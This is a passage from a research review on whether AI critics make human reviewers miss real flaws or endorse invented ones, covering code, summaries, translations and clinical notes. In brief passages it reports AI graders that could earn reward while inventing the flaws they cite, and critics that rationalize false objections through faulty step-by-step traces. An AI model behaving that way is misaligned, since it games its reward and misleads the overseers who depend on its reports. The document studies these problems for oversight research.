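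A reviewer who accepts a real but trivial flaw has not made an error of commission. But critics often claim both that a flaw exists and that it is serious. Suppose the critic notes that the "/safedir" function only opens files for reading and adds that this makes the function unfit for use. A reviewer who agrees and cuts the rating from 6 to 3 has endorsed a false claim about severity. Experimenters should record this as a commission, but separately from endorsements of invented flaws, because running a program can expose an invented bug but can't settle how much a real one matters.

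### Reassurance and distraction

When a critic finds nothing, it may return an empty critique or write "no problems found". If the answer does have a flaw and the reviewer misses it, the reviewer has made an error of omission in both cases. The written version is a borderline case because the reviewer has also believed a false statement. It still counts as an omission because the finished review leaves out a real flaw and doesn't include an invented one.

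Reassurances may still be worth recording separately. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI models notes, some of them fabricated, about C and C++ code the models were checking for security holes. One model detected 75% of real holes when given true notes, but 64% when it was falsely assured, about the same operations, that a missing safety check was present. When the model was wrongly told that safe code lacked a check, its accuracy on that code rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the check and found it. These were notes to AI models about particular lines of code, and a general "no problems found" may affect people differently.

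Liu and Gao use true notes as the baseline, which isolates the effect of the tool being wrong rather than right. An unaided baseline instead measures the effect of a wrong tool compared with no tool. The two effects can differ widely. In the prescribing experiment, wrong alerts increased omissions by about 29 points compared with no alerts, but by about 70 points compared with correct alerts.

A false flag can distract a reviewer from real errors even if the reviewer rejects it. Suppose the reviewer spends ten minutes refuting the flag about ".." and never notices that the function returns a closed file. The table records a correct rejection and an omission. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports signs of this kind of influence in a feasibility study, where a detailed AI critique affected which issues human supervisors attended to. To measure the effect, experimenters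 would have to show another group the same critique without the false flag. Correct flags can distract people too, so greater precision would not necessarily solve the problem.

### From flaws to ratings and preferences

A rating can be correct even when the review contains both an omission and a commission, because the two errors can cancel out. Suppose an answer has one real flaw and deserves 5 out of 7. The reviewer misses that flaw, endorses a false one of about the same weight, and gives the answer a 5.

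*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes the same problem in training an AI model to grade mathematical proofs. The grader could earn full reward by predicting the correct score for a flawed proof while inventing the problems it cited, so the developers trained another model to judge whether the cited problems existed and justified the score. Experiments on human reviewers need a similar check, with errors counted flaw by flaw. A correct rating based on an invented flaw may do no harm as a training example for a reward model, but anyone who uses the written review to repair the answer will change something that worked and leave the real bug in place.

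When a reviewer chooses between two answers, an error matters only if it reverses their order. Suppose answer A deserves 6 and answer B deserves 5. Accepting a false criticism of A (a commission) or overlooking a flaw in B (an omission) can make B look better. The same errors with A and B swapped only widen A's lead. A reviewer's choice of B therefore doesn't show which kind of error they made. It doesn't show how large the error was either, because the error needed to reverse the order depends on the gap between the answers. The number of wrong preferences thus depends on how closely matched the answers were as well as on how well people reviewed them.

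### How far the cockpit comparison goes

Cockpit aids and AI critics can both miss a real problem or flag one that doesn't exist, and using either can lead a person to check less. A programmer who can run the code under review can test the critic's claims, much as a pilot can check a cockpit aid against the gauges.

Skitka's participants could read accurate gauges at a glance, and the medical students had a reliable drug reference, but many reviewers have no such source to check against. In one part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues asked doctors to answer medical exam questions and evaluate an AI model's answers. The doctors could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, but their own answers agreed with the official key only 51% to 59% of the time. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI model usually got wrong, so these were probably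 harder than average, but difficult questions are also where a reviewer most needs help. Cooper and colleagues assume that nobody has access to the right answers to philosophical questions, though they think people can still judge individual arguments.

A reviewer who spends half an hour investigating a critic's false flag and still accepts it has made an error of commission. The error may not show automation bias, though, since the reviewer may have had nothing better than the critic to rely on.

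*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique as valid if a particular checker, working within a limited budget, upholds it on the basis of supplied evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test. This rule can be used when nobody has an answer key, but it would be a poor way to measure commissions. If the checker is the reviewer, every flag the reviewer upholds is valid, and errors of commission become impossible by definition.

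The other big difference between a critique and an alarm is that a critique gives reasons, so the reviewer has a specific claim to test. Nie and colleagues found that an AI model was much better at judging whether a particular proposed error invalidated a solution than at judging the whole solution. Its score rose from 0.68 for whole solutions to 0.90 for proposed errors, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

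A critic's reasons can also mislead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes AI critics that objected to correct programs by tracing the code incorrectly, step by step, and then rationalizing the conclusion. Some of the AI judges gave plausible explanations of their own for wrong decisions. A human reviewer who follows a faulty trace line by line may feel that they have checked the objection, but the trace comes from the same critic that raised it. To check it independently, as a pilot checks an alarm against a gauge, they would have to run the program or work through it themselves.

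### What it takes to count the errors

To count omissions, experimenters need some known flaws that the critic did not flag. They can create these by inserting bugs, and they don't need to know about every flaw in the answer.

Counting commissions is harder because it requires flags that are known to be false, so somebody has to establish that the flagged part of the answer is *not* wrong. An inserted bug doesn't help, since the rest of the program may contain bugs that nobody has noticed. Whether a flag counts as false can also depend on where it falls in the answer. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models check proofs, does not count an objection to a step after the first fatal error as a false positive. This is sensible because after a fatal error it is often unclear whether the later steps are wrong in their own right.

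Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to provide annotated errors for research on overseeing AI. It has five parts:

| Dataset | Material | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance, each with a correct and a corrupted solution | Location and description of the inserted error |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions with an AI model's answers | Doctors' evaluations of the answers |
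| CELS | 452 AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Experts' verdict on every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions, each with a correct and a deliberately misleading solution | The step where the first error occurs |
| Python650 | 648 programs, about half of them with a bug, each with an AI-written argument for and against it | Programmers' notes on what is wrong with the arguments |

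Python650 is the most useful part for studying commissions. Each correct program comes with an argument that it is faulty, which gives experimenters hundreds of ready-made false flags, along with notes on where the reasoning fails. The arguments in favor of the buggy programs can serve as false reassurances.

CELS shows how often experts disagree about whether something is a flaw. A sentence counts as flawed if at least two experts objected to it, and as ambiguous if only one did. Of the 4,843 sentences, 890 (18%) are ambiguous. If experimenters treated these as flawed, they would record omissions when reviewers passed sentences that may be fine, and if they treated them as correct, they would record commissions when reviewers accepted flags that may be right. Recchia and colleagues leave these sentences out of their tests.

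The annotations in GPQA Diamond Plus locate only the first error, so they can't be used to check whether a flag about a later step is correct. Recchia and colleagues also warn that inserted errors may differ from those a deceptive AI would make. A dataset can supply known flaws and known false flags, but experimenters still have to recruit one group of reviewers who see the critiques and a comparable group who don't.

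Where there is no answer key, randomization can partly make up for it, as Ben-Michael and colleagues show in the bail experiment. The court could not observe whether a defendant held on cash bail would have behaved well if released without it. A software team has a similar problem if it learns whether a code change was good only after approving it. The team's mistakes are

mistakes = bad changes approved + good changes rejected

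and the team never discovers how many of the rejected changes were good. But

good changes rejected = all good changes − good changes approved

If the team decides at random which changes receive an AI critique, two equally large groups will contain the same number of good changes on average. That unknown number cancels out when the team subtracts one group's wrong decisions from the other's, so the team can estimate how much the critic changes the number of wrong decisions without knowing how many there are in either group. The calculation assumes that a critique affects the outcome only through the decision to approve or reject. That assumption fails if the programmer fixes the code in response to the critique, as code review is meant to encourage.

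## Missing flaws the critic did not flag

Reviewers who work with a critic often miss flaws it does not flag, but they might have missed those flaws anyway. The critic's omission effect is the rate at which reviewers miss these flaws with the critic minus the rate at which they miss them without it. Both rates must cover the same unflagged flaws, since these may be harder to find than the flaws the critic flagged.

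In the earlier batch of programs, the critic flagged 12 of the 20 real flaws, and the reviewer missed five of the other eight, a miss rate of 62.5%. Suppose an unaided reviewer finds ten of the 12 flaws the critic flagged and three of the eight it did not, and so misses seven of the 20, or 35%. Both reviewers missed five of the eight unflagged flaws, so the omission effect is zero. Comparing 62.5% with 35% would make the critic look harmful, but only because the 35% also covers the flaws the critic flagged.

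Experimenters rarely report this comparison, although several have published enough to allow a rough estimate.

### Summaries with a planted flaw

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI made the first measurement in 2022, when they tested whether a critic helps people find flaws in summaries. Reviewers received a passage of a few pages, a question about it (for example, "What is the story's setting?") and a summary that answered the question. They had to list as many different flaws in the summary as they could.

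A language model wrote some of the summaries. A person wrote the others, some honestly and some to mislead, and each misleading summary had a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Reviewers judged all three kinds with or without the critic's help, which made six conditions. Six people worked on each question, one per condition, and none of them had seen the passage before. Those with help saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was.

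Assisted reviewers listed about 50% more flaws than unaided reviewers in about the same time. On the model's summaries, they found something wrong 78% of the time, compared with 54% for unaided reviewers, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor.

Reviewers also list more flaws when they accept the critic's false flags, so these results alone don't show that the critic helped. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to record the flaw they had planted, check whether each reviewer had found it, and judge whether the reviewer's other criticisms were valid.

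| Misleading summaries only | With critiques | Without critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the planted flaw | 45% | 27% |
| Share of reviewers' criticisms judged valid | 71% | 73% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Criticisms per summary that were both valid and new | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The gain on planted flaws is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, which suggests that reviewers did not simply accept whatever the critic wrote. But assisted reviewers listed more criticisms, so they also listed more invalid ones. The figures imply an increase from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

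People with the critic's help found slightly more new flaws than people without it. This counts against a strong omission effect, because people might find fewer new flaws if the critic led them to stop searching. But the evidence is weak, because the difference of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08. "New" also seems to mean different from the planted flaw, rather than absent from the critiques, so an assisted reviewer could add a new flaw by clicking on one of the critic's suggestions.

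The instructions may also have helped reviewers avoid omissions, because Saunders and colleagues told them to take enough time to cover every possible criticism in at least 90% of cases. Someone who only has to rate an answer has less reason to keep looking for flaws after reading eight critiques.

### What the released data could show

The 45% figure combines planted flaws that the critic flagged with planted flaws that it missed, and Saunders and colleagues do not separate them. The result for the missed flaws depends heavily on how many there were. If reviewers accepted every correct flag about a planted flaw, the possibilities include these:

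| Planted flaws the critic flagged | Remaining planted flaws that assisted reviewers found |
|---|---|
| 25% | 27% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 40% | 8% |

The published 45% is consistent with both the first row, where assisted reviewers do as well on the flaws the critic missed as unaided reviewers did on all flaws, and the last row, where assisted reviewers miss nearly everything the critic missed.

Assisted reviewers wrote roughly half as many criticisms of their own as unaided reviewers did. The number of the model's critiques they used was about equal to the number of flaws unaided reviewers found. They may have searched less, or the critic may already have made the points they would have written, so the drop in their own criticisms also doesn't settle whether they missed more of the flaws the critic didn't flag.

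OpenAI released the data, including the critiques that reviewers saw, the criticisms they used or wrote, and the planted flaws. Anyone could use it to isolate the omissions:

1. For each misleading summary, read the critiques and decide whether any of them describes the planted flaw.
2. Keep only the summaries for which none does.
3. Compare how often assisted and unaided reviewers found the planted flaw in those summaries.

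One assisted and one unaided person reviewed each misleading summary, so the last step would compare people on identical flaws. The sample would be small, though, because the published standard errors suggest there were only about 80 to 100 misleading summaries. If the critic missed the planted flaw in 60 of them, assisted reviewers' detection rate would have to be about 16 percentage points lower than unaided reviewers' for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Unaided reviewers found only 27% of the planted flaws, so the analysis could reveal a drastic omission effect but not a moderate one.

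### Developers who started from an AI's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) describes a similar experiment in which 29 participants reviewed short Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. The participants averaged 11 years of programming experience, and all but one worked as professional developers. The researchers had planted 48 flaws across 12 programs, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors.

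The developers completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked from scratch. In the second, they started from a review written by ChatGPT using GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that covered every planted flaw and nothing else. The researchers wrote this complete review, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was generated automatically.

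| | From scratch | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the finished review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted flaws found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

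ChatGPT's review led developers to report more issues but no more of the planted flaws. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two other developers rated the planted flaws 2.2 on average and ChatGPT's additional issues 1.6. One of its minor comments recommended adding explanations to code that was already fairly clear, but it missed a serious bug in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and developers were about equally confident in their reviews in all three conditions.

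Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers concentrated on the places the AI had named instead of searching elsewhere, as the attention account of cockpit errors would predict. Their main evidence is in the last row of the table. Individual developers commented on about as many lines with an AI review as without one, but those with the AI review were more likely to choose the same lines as each other. In one Java program, three developers working from scratch raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Three developers who started from ChatGPT's review raised three such issues.

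This overlap could arise even if people search the rest of the program as carefully as before, because they start from the same list and keep most of it. It still matters to a team that relies on a second reviewer, because two people who have read the same AI review are less likely to catch flaws the other missed.

The planted flaws are better evidence of omissions. ChatGPT flagged an average of 42% of them, and its users found a median of 50%. If users kept all of its correct flags, they found 8 of every 58 unflagged flaws, or 14%. If they kept only four fifths of those flags, they found 28% of the unflagged flaws. Developers working from scratch found 50% of all planted flaws. The calculation is rough because it mixes a mean with medians, but the gap is large. Users may have missed flaws because ChatGPT didn't flag them, or those flaws may have been harder to find than average.

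Researchers still rely on this experiment, although the AI model it used is now old. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cited it as the controlled evidence that AI reviews redirect reviewers' attention.

### What developers report

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI review tool in industry, quotes a developer who feared that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

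In July and August 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). About 1,000 to 1,200 of them answered each question about problems with AI review. The most common complaint was that AI comments had not caught all the important issues. Of those who answered, 54% said this happened at least half the time.

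That figure is a share of developers, so it does not mean the tools miss 54% of important issues. A tool can catch most important issues and still often miss at least one. If every code change had five important issues and a tool had an 87% chance of flagging each one, it would miss at least one issue in half of all changes.

The survey is also a poor measure of how often reviewers make errors of omission, because developers can report only the misses that someone eventually noticed.

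In the same survey, 46% said that at least half the time they worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Still, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. The worry and the reported improvement could both be justified, because an AI reviewer can help people find more flaws overall while making them less likely to find the ones it misses.

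People might also check less for reasons other than AI review. Newman and colleagues found that 47% of developers fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before AI began writing code, while 19% fell short less often. Developers also said that AI had made code changes larger and more numerous, which would strain reviewers even without an AI critic.

### The same errors with and without highlights

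The closest tests of the omission effect come from machine translation, where the critic flags words as wrong by highlighting them but gives no reasons.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had professional translators mark errors in English-to-German translations and then score each translation from 0 to 100. Some started with highlights from a critic based on GPT-4 and could edit them. As a test of attention, the researchers corrupted a few words in 12 of every 100 passages and made sure the critic did not highlight them. People judged these corrupted passages both with and without the critic.

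Assisted reviewers marked 71% of the corrupted words, compared with 56% for unaided reviewers. If highlights had made people stop looking elsewhere, assisted reviewers should have marked a smaller share than unaided ones.

The scores were less favorable to the critic. Each reviewer also saw the original version of every corrupted passage. Unaided reviewers scored the corrupted version lower than the original in 86% of cases, while assisted reviewers did so in 76%. Chance would produce some of these lower scores, but unaided reviewers probably noticed many corrupted words that they didn't mark. They may have been less inclined to mark anything, since their finished work averaged only 0.45 marks per passage, compared with 1.63 with the critic's help. The 15-point advantage for assisted reviewers may therefore partly reflect how people recorded errors, rather than how many they noticed.

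The test was also easy. In one example, the corrupted sentence about postponing a meeting ends with "squirrels are never". People who notice such nonsense might still overlook a wrong date.

In the same experiment, when the critic highlighted nothing in a passage, reviewers added no marks of their own 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the critic had high recall, but reviewers who had stopped looking for flaws would also have added no marks.

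*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with more realistic planted errors. In the main part, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. For each language, three translators worked without highlights, and three worked with each of three kinds of highlight. One kind came from a model trained on human error annotations, another from the translation model's uncertainty, and the third from edits that other professionals had agreed on. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers, missing negations and wrong acronyms.

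Translators corrected 60% to 63% of these errors with highlights and 44% without. The trained model failed to highlight three of the 13 in either language:

| Error that the trained model did not highlight | Corrected with its highlights | Corrected without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | 50% | 100% |
| Wrong acronym (first text) | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong acronym (second text) | 25% | 0% |
| Average | 36% | 39% |

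The groups with and without highlights had the same unflagged errors to correct, and their average correction rates are almost equal. But each percentage comes from only six people, so one person's choice can change it by 17 points. The result for the added text does look like an omission effect, since everyone without highlights corrected it and only half of those with highlights did.

Sarti and colleagues also measured how often translators edited the words each tool left unhighlighted, and compared this with how often translators without highlights edited the same words.

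| Language and type of text | Unhighlighted characters edited, with highlights | Same characters edited, without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, biomedical | 5–7% | 8–9% |
| Dutch, social media | 7–11% | 15–17% |
| Italian, biomedical | 5–11% | 2% |
| Italian, social media | 13–18% | 4–7% |

Dutch translators with highlights edited the rest of the text less, which is consistent with an omission effect, but Italian translators with highlights edited it more. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part. A simpler possibility is that the three Italian translators without highlights happened to be light editors and the three Dutch ones heavy editors. Without highlights, the Italians changed 5% of the text and the Dutch 14%. The groups with highlights differed less, at 12–16% for Italian and 9–11% for Dutch. Some edits may also reflect taste rather than correct a flaw.

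After noticing errors that the highlights had missed, some translators reported "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence", which would prevent errors of omission.

### Are the remaining flaws simply harder?

The two translation experiments show no consistent omission effect when they hold the errors constant. That makes the rival explanation more plausible, at least for experiments such as Tufano's that compare different flaws. Critics may find the easy flaws and leave the hard ones, which people would miss with or without help.

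This is especially plausible for the 2022 experiment on summaries. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on criticisms written by people from the same pool as the reviewers, and they thought the critic was unlikely to write criticisms that those people would not have written themselves. It should therefore be best at finding flaws that the reviewers can already find.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges that compare a medical consultation with the written note and look for problems. The researchers paired each flawed note with an intact copy and recorded how often a judge gave the flawed one a lower score. Eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was missing a fact. Guessing would give 50%. Flaws that are hard for an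 AI model to detect are not necessarily hard for a person.

Fox and colleagues explain that a missing fact leaves no text for the model to check. They cite a separate experiment in which physicians caught missing information about as often as other errors. An AI critic would therefore fail to flag many omissions that a doctor could find.

AI critics seem to be generally weak at noticing missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. Litvak did not test human reviewers on the same papers.

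*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares people and AI models as reviewers of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work. Comments about missing content made up 24.6% of the human reviewers' comments and 5.4% of the AI reviewers'. When three AI reviewers examined changes on which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns, each reproduced less than 4% of them, and together they reproduced 6.9%. This test shows that people can find many flaws that AI reviewers miss, but it overstates the human advantage because it includes only concerns that a person had already found.

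These differences make it less likely that harder flaws fully explain the result of Tufano's experiment. Developers found the same share of planted flaws with and without ChatGPT's review. If the review had no omission effect, developers working from scratch must have found as many of the flagged flaws as the review's users kept, between 80% and 100%. Yet they found only half of the planted flaws overall, so this could be true only if ChatGPT flagged almost exactly the flaws that people find easily.

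Chance could also explain the result, since each condition had only 24 reviews. Given the standard error Tufano and colleagues report, the true share of planted flaws found with ChatGPT's help could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. If it were two thirds, reviewers using ChatGPT would have found roughly half of the flaws it did not flag, and there would be no sign of an omission effect.

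The complete reviews in the same experiment covered only the planted flaws, so every other issue in those programs was unflagged. Developers who started from a complete review added 5.6 other issues on average, while those working from scratch reported about 5.7 (7.7 issues in total, about two of which were planted flaws). So the complete review didn't noticeably reduce the number of other issues people reported. Nobody checked whether all these issues were real, and many were minor. The complete reviews were also less than half as long as ChatGPT's, and checking four comments may leave a reviewer more attention for the rest of the program than checking nine.

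## Endorsing flaws that are not there

Each comment a critic writes gives the reviewer another chance to approve something false. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers kept about four fifths of the issues in ChatGPT's review, but nobody established how many of those issues were real. Outside developers graded the severity of the additional issues on a scale that had no option for an issue that did not exist.

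Developers deleted a fifth of the flags in ChatGPT's reviews but practically nothing from the complete reviews, which were correct throughout, so they were not simply approving whatever they received. The deleted flags could have been false ones, trivial ones or correct ones that the developers misjudged, so these figures don't show how often developers endorsed false flags.

### The CriticGPT experiment

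McAleese and colleagues counted the false flags in an AI critic's reviews before and after people edited them. The critic dates from 2024, so its error rates are out of date.

To get programs with known flaws, the researchers paid contractors to insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers. In one example, a function that correctly built a list of *n* separate empty lists was changed to use `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats a single list *n* times, so that a change to one entry changes them all. The contractor then described the bug as a reviewer who had found it would. Contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed their bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. A second set of programs had natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught in ChatGPT's answers. These were milder and easier for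 people to find.

The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique and declined only 4% of the tasks. At its usual length setting, CriticGPT commented on about four passages per critique. Reviewers who had its help edited its critique and seldom added comments of their own.

Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it missed any severe problem and whether it contained at least one "fake problem".

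People working alone reported fake problems least often, followed by people with CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT. The assisted reviewers' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. McAleese and colleagues show the rates as bars without printing the numbers, so the order is more certain than the size of the gaps.

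Assisted reviewers' critiques contained fewer false flags than CriticGPT's but more than critiques by people working alone, so the reviewers must have deleted some false flags and probably kept others. When OpenAI announced the work, it acknowledged that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing the critic's hallucinations, but it did not say how often.

Dividing the assisted reviewers' rate of fake problems by CriticGPT's gives only a rough estimate of the endorsement rate. The estimate would be too high if critiques often contain several false flags. A reviewer who deletes one of two false flags has endorsed only half of them, but the critique still counts as having a fake problem. The estimate could also be too low, because the raters came from the same pool of contractors as the reviewers. A false flag that convinces a reviewer may also convince a rater, who then won't record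 it as fake. The count mostly covers false flags that contractors can recognize, and those are also the ones reviewers would delete.

McAleese and colleagues had reasons to worry that contractors would endorse flaws that were not there. They write that contractors may struggle to validate critiques that make obscure claims, and they found that some lacked knowledge the tasks required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Raters also agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about the other questions they were asked.

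Deleting false flags did not make the critiques visibly better overall. On the natural bugs, raters preferred assisted reviewers' critiques to unaided ones 60.4% of the time and CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided ones 62.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Raters had instructions to favor accurate critiques, so either they gave little weight to the false flags that reviewers had removed, or reviewers had also removed something useful.

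A smaller experiment tested contractors' judgments directly. They had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic, an early version, could not find the bugs. False flags may also have contributed, since a contractor who believed a false report of a fatal bug in the passing solution would have had a reason to choose the failing one.

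### Answers once rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic over a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

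McAleese and colleagues conclude that the critic identified hundreds of errors. It very likely found many, but the 18-point gap does not measure how many, because the two percentages describe different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers on which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. A critic that changed nobody's mind would still produce a gap if it tended to flag answers that a second rater would have marked down anyway.

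Suppose the critic reported a problem in a share *f* of the answers. If every answer that an unaided second rater would mark down fell within that share, the unaided rate among the flagged answers would be

6% / *f*

If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, this comes to 24%, and selection could explain the whole gap. If it flagged half, selection could explain at most 6 of the 18 points. McAleese and colleagues do not state *f*. Some selection is almost certain, but the extreme case is unlikely because the critic would have to flag every answer that a second rater would have disliked.

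The rest of the gap comes from showing people the critique, and it includes both real catches and errors of commission. Nobody checked the contractors' verdicts against an independent standard. An essay or a piece of advice also can't be run like a program, so a contractor who reads a plausible objection may have little to test it against. The question may also have affected the results, because contractors with critiques had to say whether the critique had found a serious problem, which encourages a different kind of answer than asking for a fresh rating.

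False flags occurred in this data. McAleese and colleagues report that prioritizing the critiques their reward model scored highest raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinations. Contractors found no substantial problem in 76% of the cases, although every case came with a critique that reported something wrong, so they were willing to reject a critique or treat its complaint as minor. In some of those cases, they may have wrongly dismissed a real problem.

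A better comparison would have another group of raters review the same flagged answers without the critiques, which would remove the selection effect. Experts could then examine the answers that only the assisted group marked down and separate real flaws from errors of commission.

### Thirteen findings that an AI panel had refused

Clinicians who checked flags in August 2026 rejected almost none. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes had written about 142 medical consultations. An AI model searched the notes for errors and proposed 5,898 that it rated important enough to review. Two AI models, including the one that had proposed the errors, then tried to refute each finding. They were told to refute it if doing so was "at all defensible", and a third model settled disagreements. Only 618 findings, about one in ten, survived.

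Two clinicians checked samples of the results. Each saw the full note and transcript, with surviving and refused findings mixed together and no labels to tell them apart.

| Clinician | Surviving findings judged genuine | Refused findings judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| A physician who co-wrote the study | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| An independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The clinicians endorsed all 13 findings that the panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether nearly all the flagged errors were real or whether clinicians asked to check flags simply accept them.

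There is good evidence that the panel was too strict for its refusals to prove that a flag was false. The 13 came from findings that the panel itself had rated important. Its recorded reasons for refusing the physician's nine include that the note followed a documentation convention and that the error was immaterial. Neither reason means that nothing was wrong. Fox and colleagues also reran 1,295 of the findings with one of the panel's models and a more lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share that the model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. For text filed under the wrong heading, the strict panel accepted 4.3% of findings, and the model with the lenient instruction accepted 88.5%. Whether endorsing such a finding is an error of commission depends mostly on how strict the standard is.

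A lenient standard could explain 13 endorsements out of 13, though that result would be somewhat unlikely. In the rerun, the lenient model accepted about 77% of the findings that the panel had rejected. At that rate, 13 acceptances in a row would happen about 3% of the time. The model accepted important findings somewhat more often than average, and at a rate of 85% the chance would be about one in eight. The 13 findings were also not fully independent, since two concerned the same conversation about a medicine, written up by different scribes.

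The evidence for acquiescence is that the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 findings they saw. In another session, the physician reviewed ten missing-information findings that the panel had refused, gave a verdict on eight, and agreed with the panel on all eight. The physician may have been able to tell serious omissions from trivial ones, but someone who tends to agree with the judgment under review, whether a flag or a refusal, would likely have given the same verdicts.

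Clinicians in general do not accept every flag. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If all ten had accepted every flag, they would have agreed perfectly, so at least some must have rejected a good many.

Strictness is the better-supported explanation, but the study could hardly have detected acquiescence, because none of the 46 findings was known to be false. Including a few deliberately false findings, such as a claim that the note gives the wrong dose when the transcript clearly confirms the dose, would have shown whether the clinicians were checking the findings.

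### Developers who say no

Software developers often reject AI reviewers' flags. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which takes its title from one developer's reply, covers 54,713 review comments that three AI agents left on 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

These rates do not measure endorsement, because a developer can close a discussion after deciding to ignore the comment, or fix the problem and leave the discussion open. Cynthia and colleagues therefore read 470 unresolved discussions in which the code's author had replied to the agent. The table regroups their categories by what the reply implies about the agent's comment.

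| What the reply implies | Discussions |
|---|---|
| The flaw does not exist: the comment is wrong, the behavior is intended, or the code already handles the case | 116 |
| The developer disagrees with the comment or doubts it | 39 |
| The code reflects a deliberate choice, a preference or an acceptable trade-off | 94 |
| The comment is not worth acting on | 11 |
| The developer accepts, postpones, delegates or wants to discuss the point | 206 |
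| Other | 4 |

In about a quarter of the discussions, the developer denied that there was a flaw. Some of these denials are easy to believe because the developer could refute the flag by pointing at the text. One developer answered a warning about unsafe input with "4 lines above is the check". In another case, an agent complained about the grammar of a message that already had the correct singular form.

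Other denials could be errors of dismissal. When an agent warned of a timing problem, the developer answered, "I don't think there's a bug here". Timing bugs may appear only once in thousands of runs, so a program that seems to work is weak evidence against one. Cynthia and colleagues sorted the discussions by what developers wrote, so a developer who wrongly called a correct flag a false positive would be counted in the first row of the table with those who were right. Any number of those 116 could be errors of dismissal, although none and all are both implausible.

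Less active contributors called a comment factually wrong in 35 of their 186 discussions (19%), while each project's core developers did so in 32 of 284 (11%). Core developers know the code better, so if every such reply were correct, one might expect them to call comments wrong at least as often. Perhaps the less active contributors dismissed more correct comments. This is weak evidence, though, because the two groups were replying to different comments and may have received different proportions of bad ones.

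Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, 14,596 received no reply, which is a bigger gap in the data. Developers may have found them wrong, found them correct but unimportant, or never read them.

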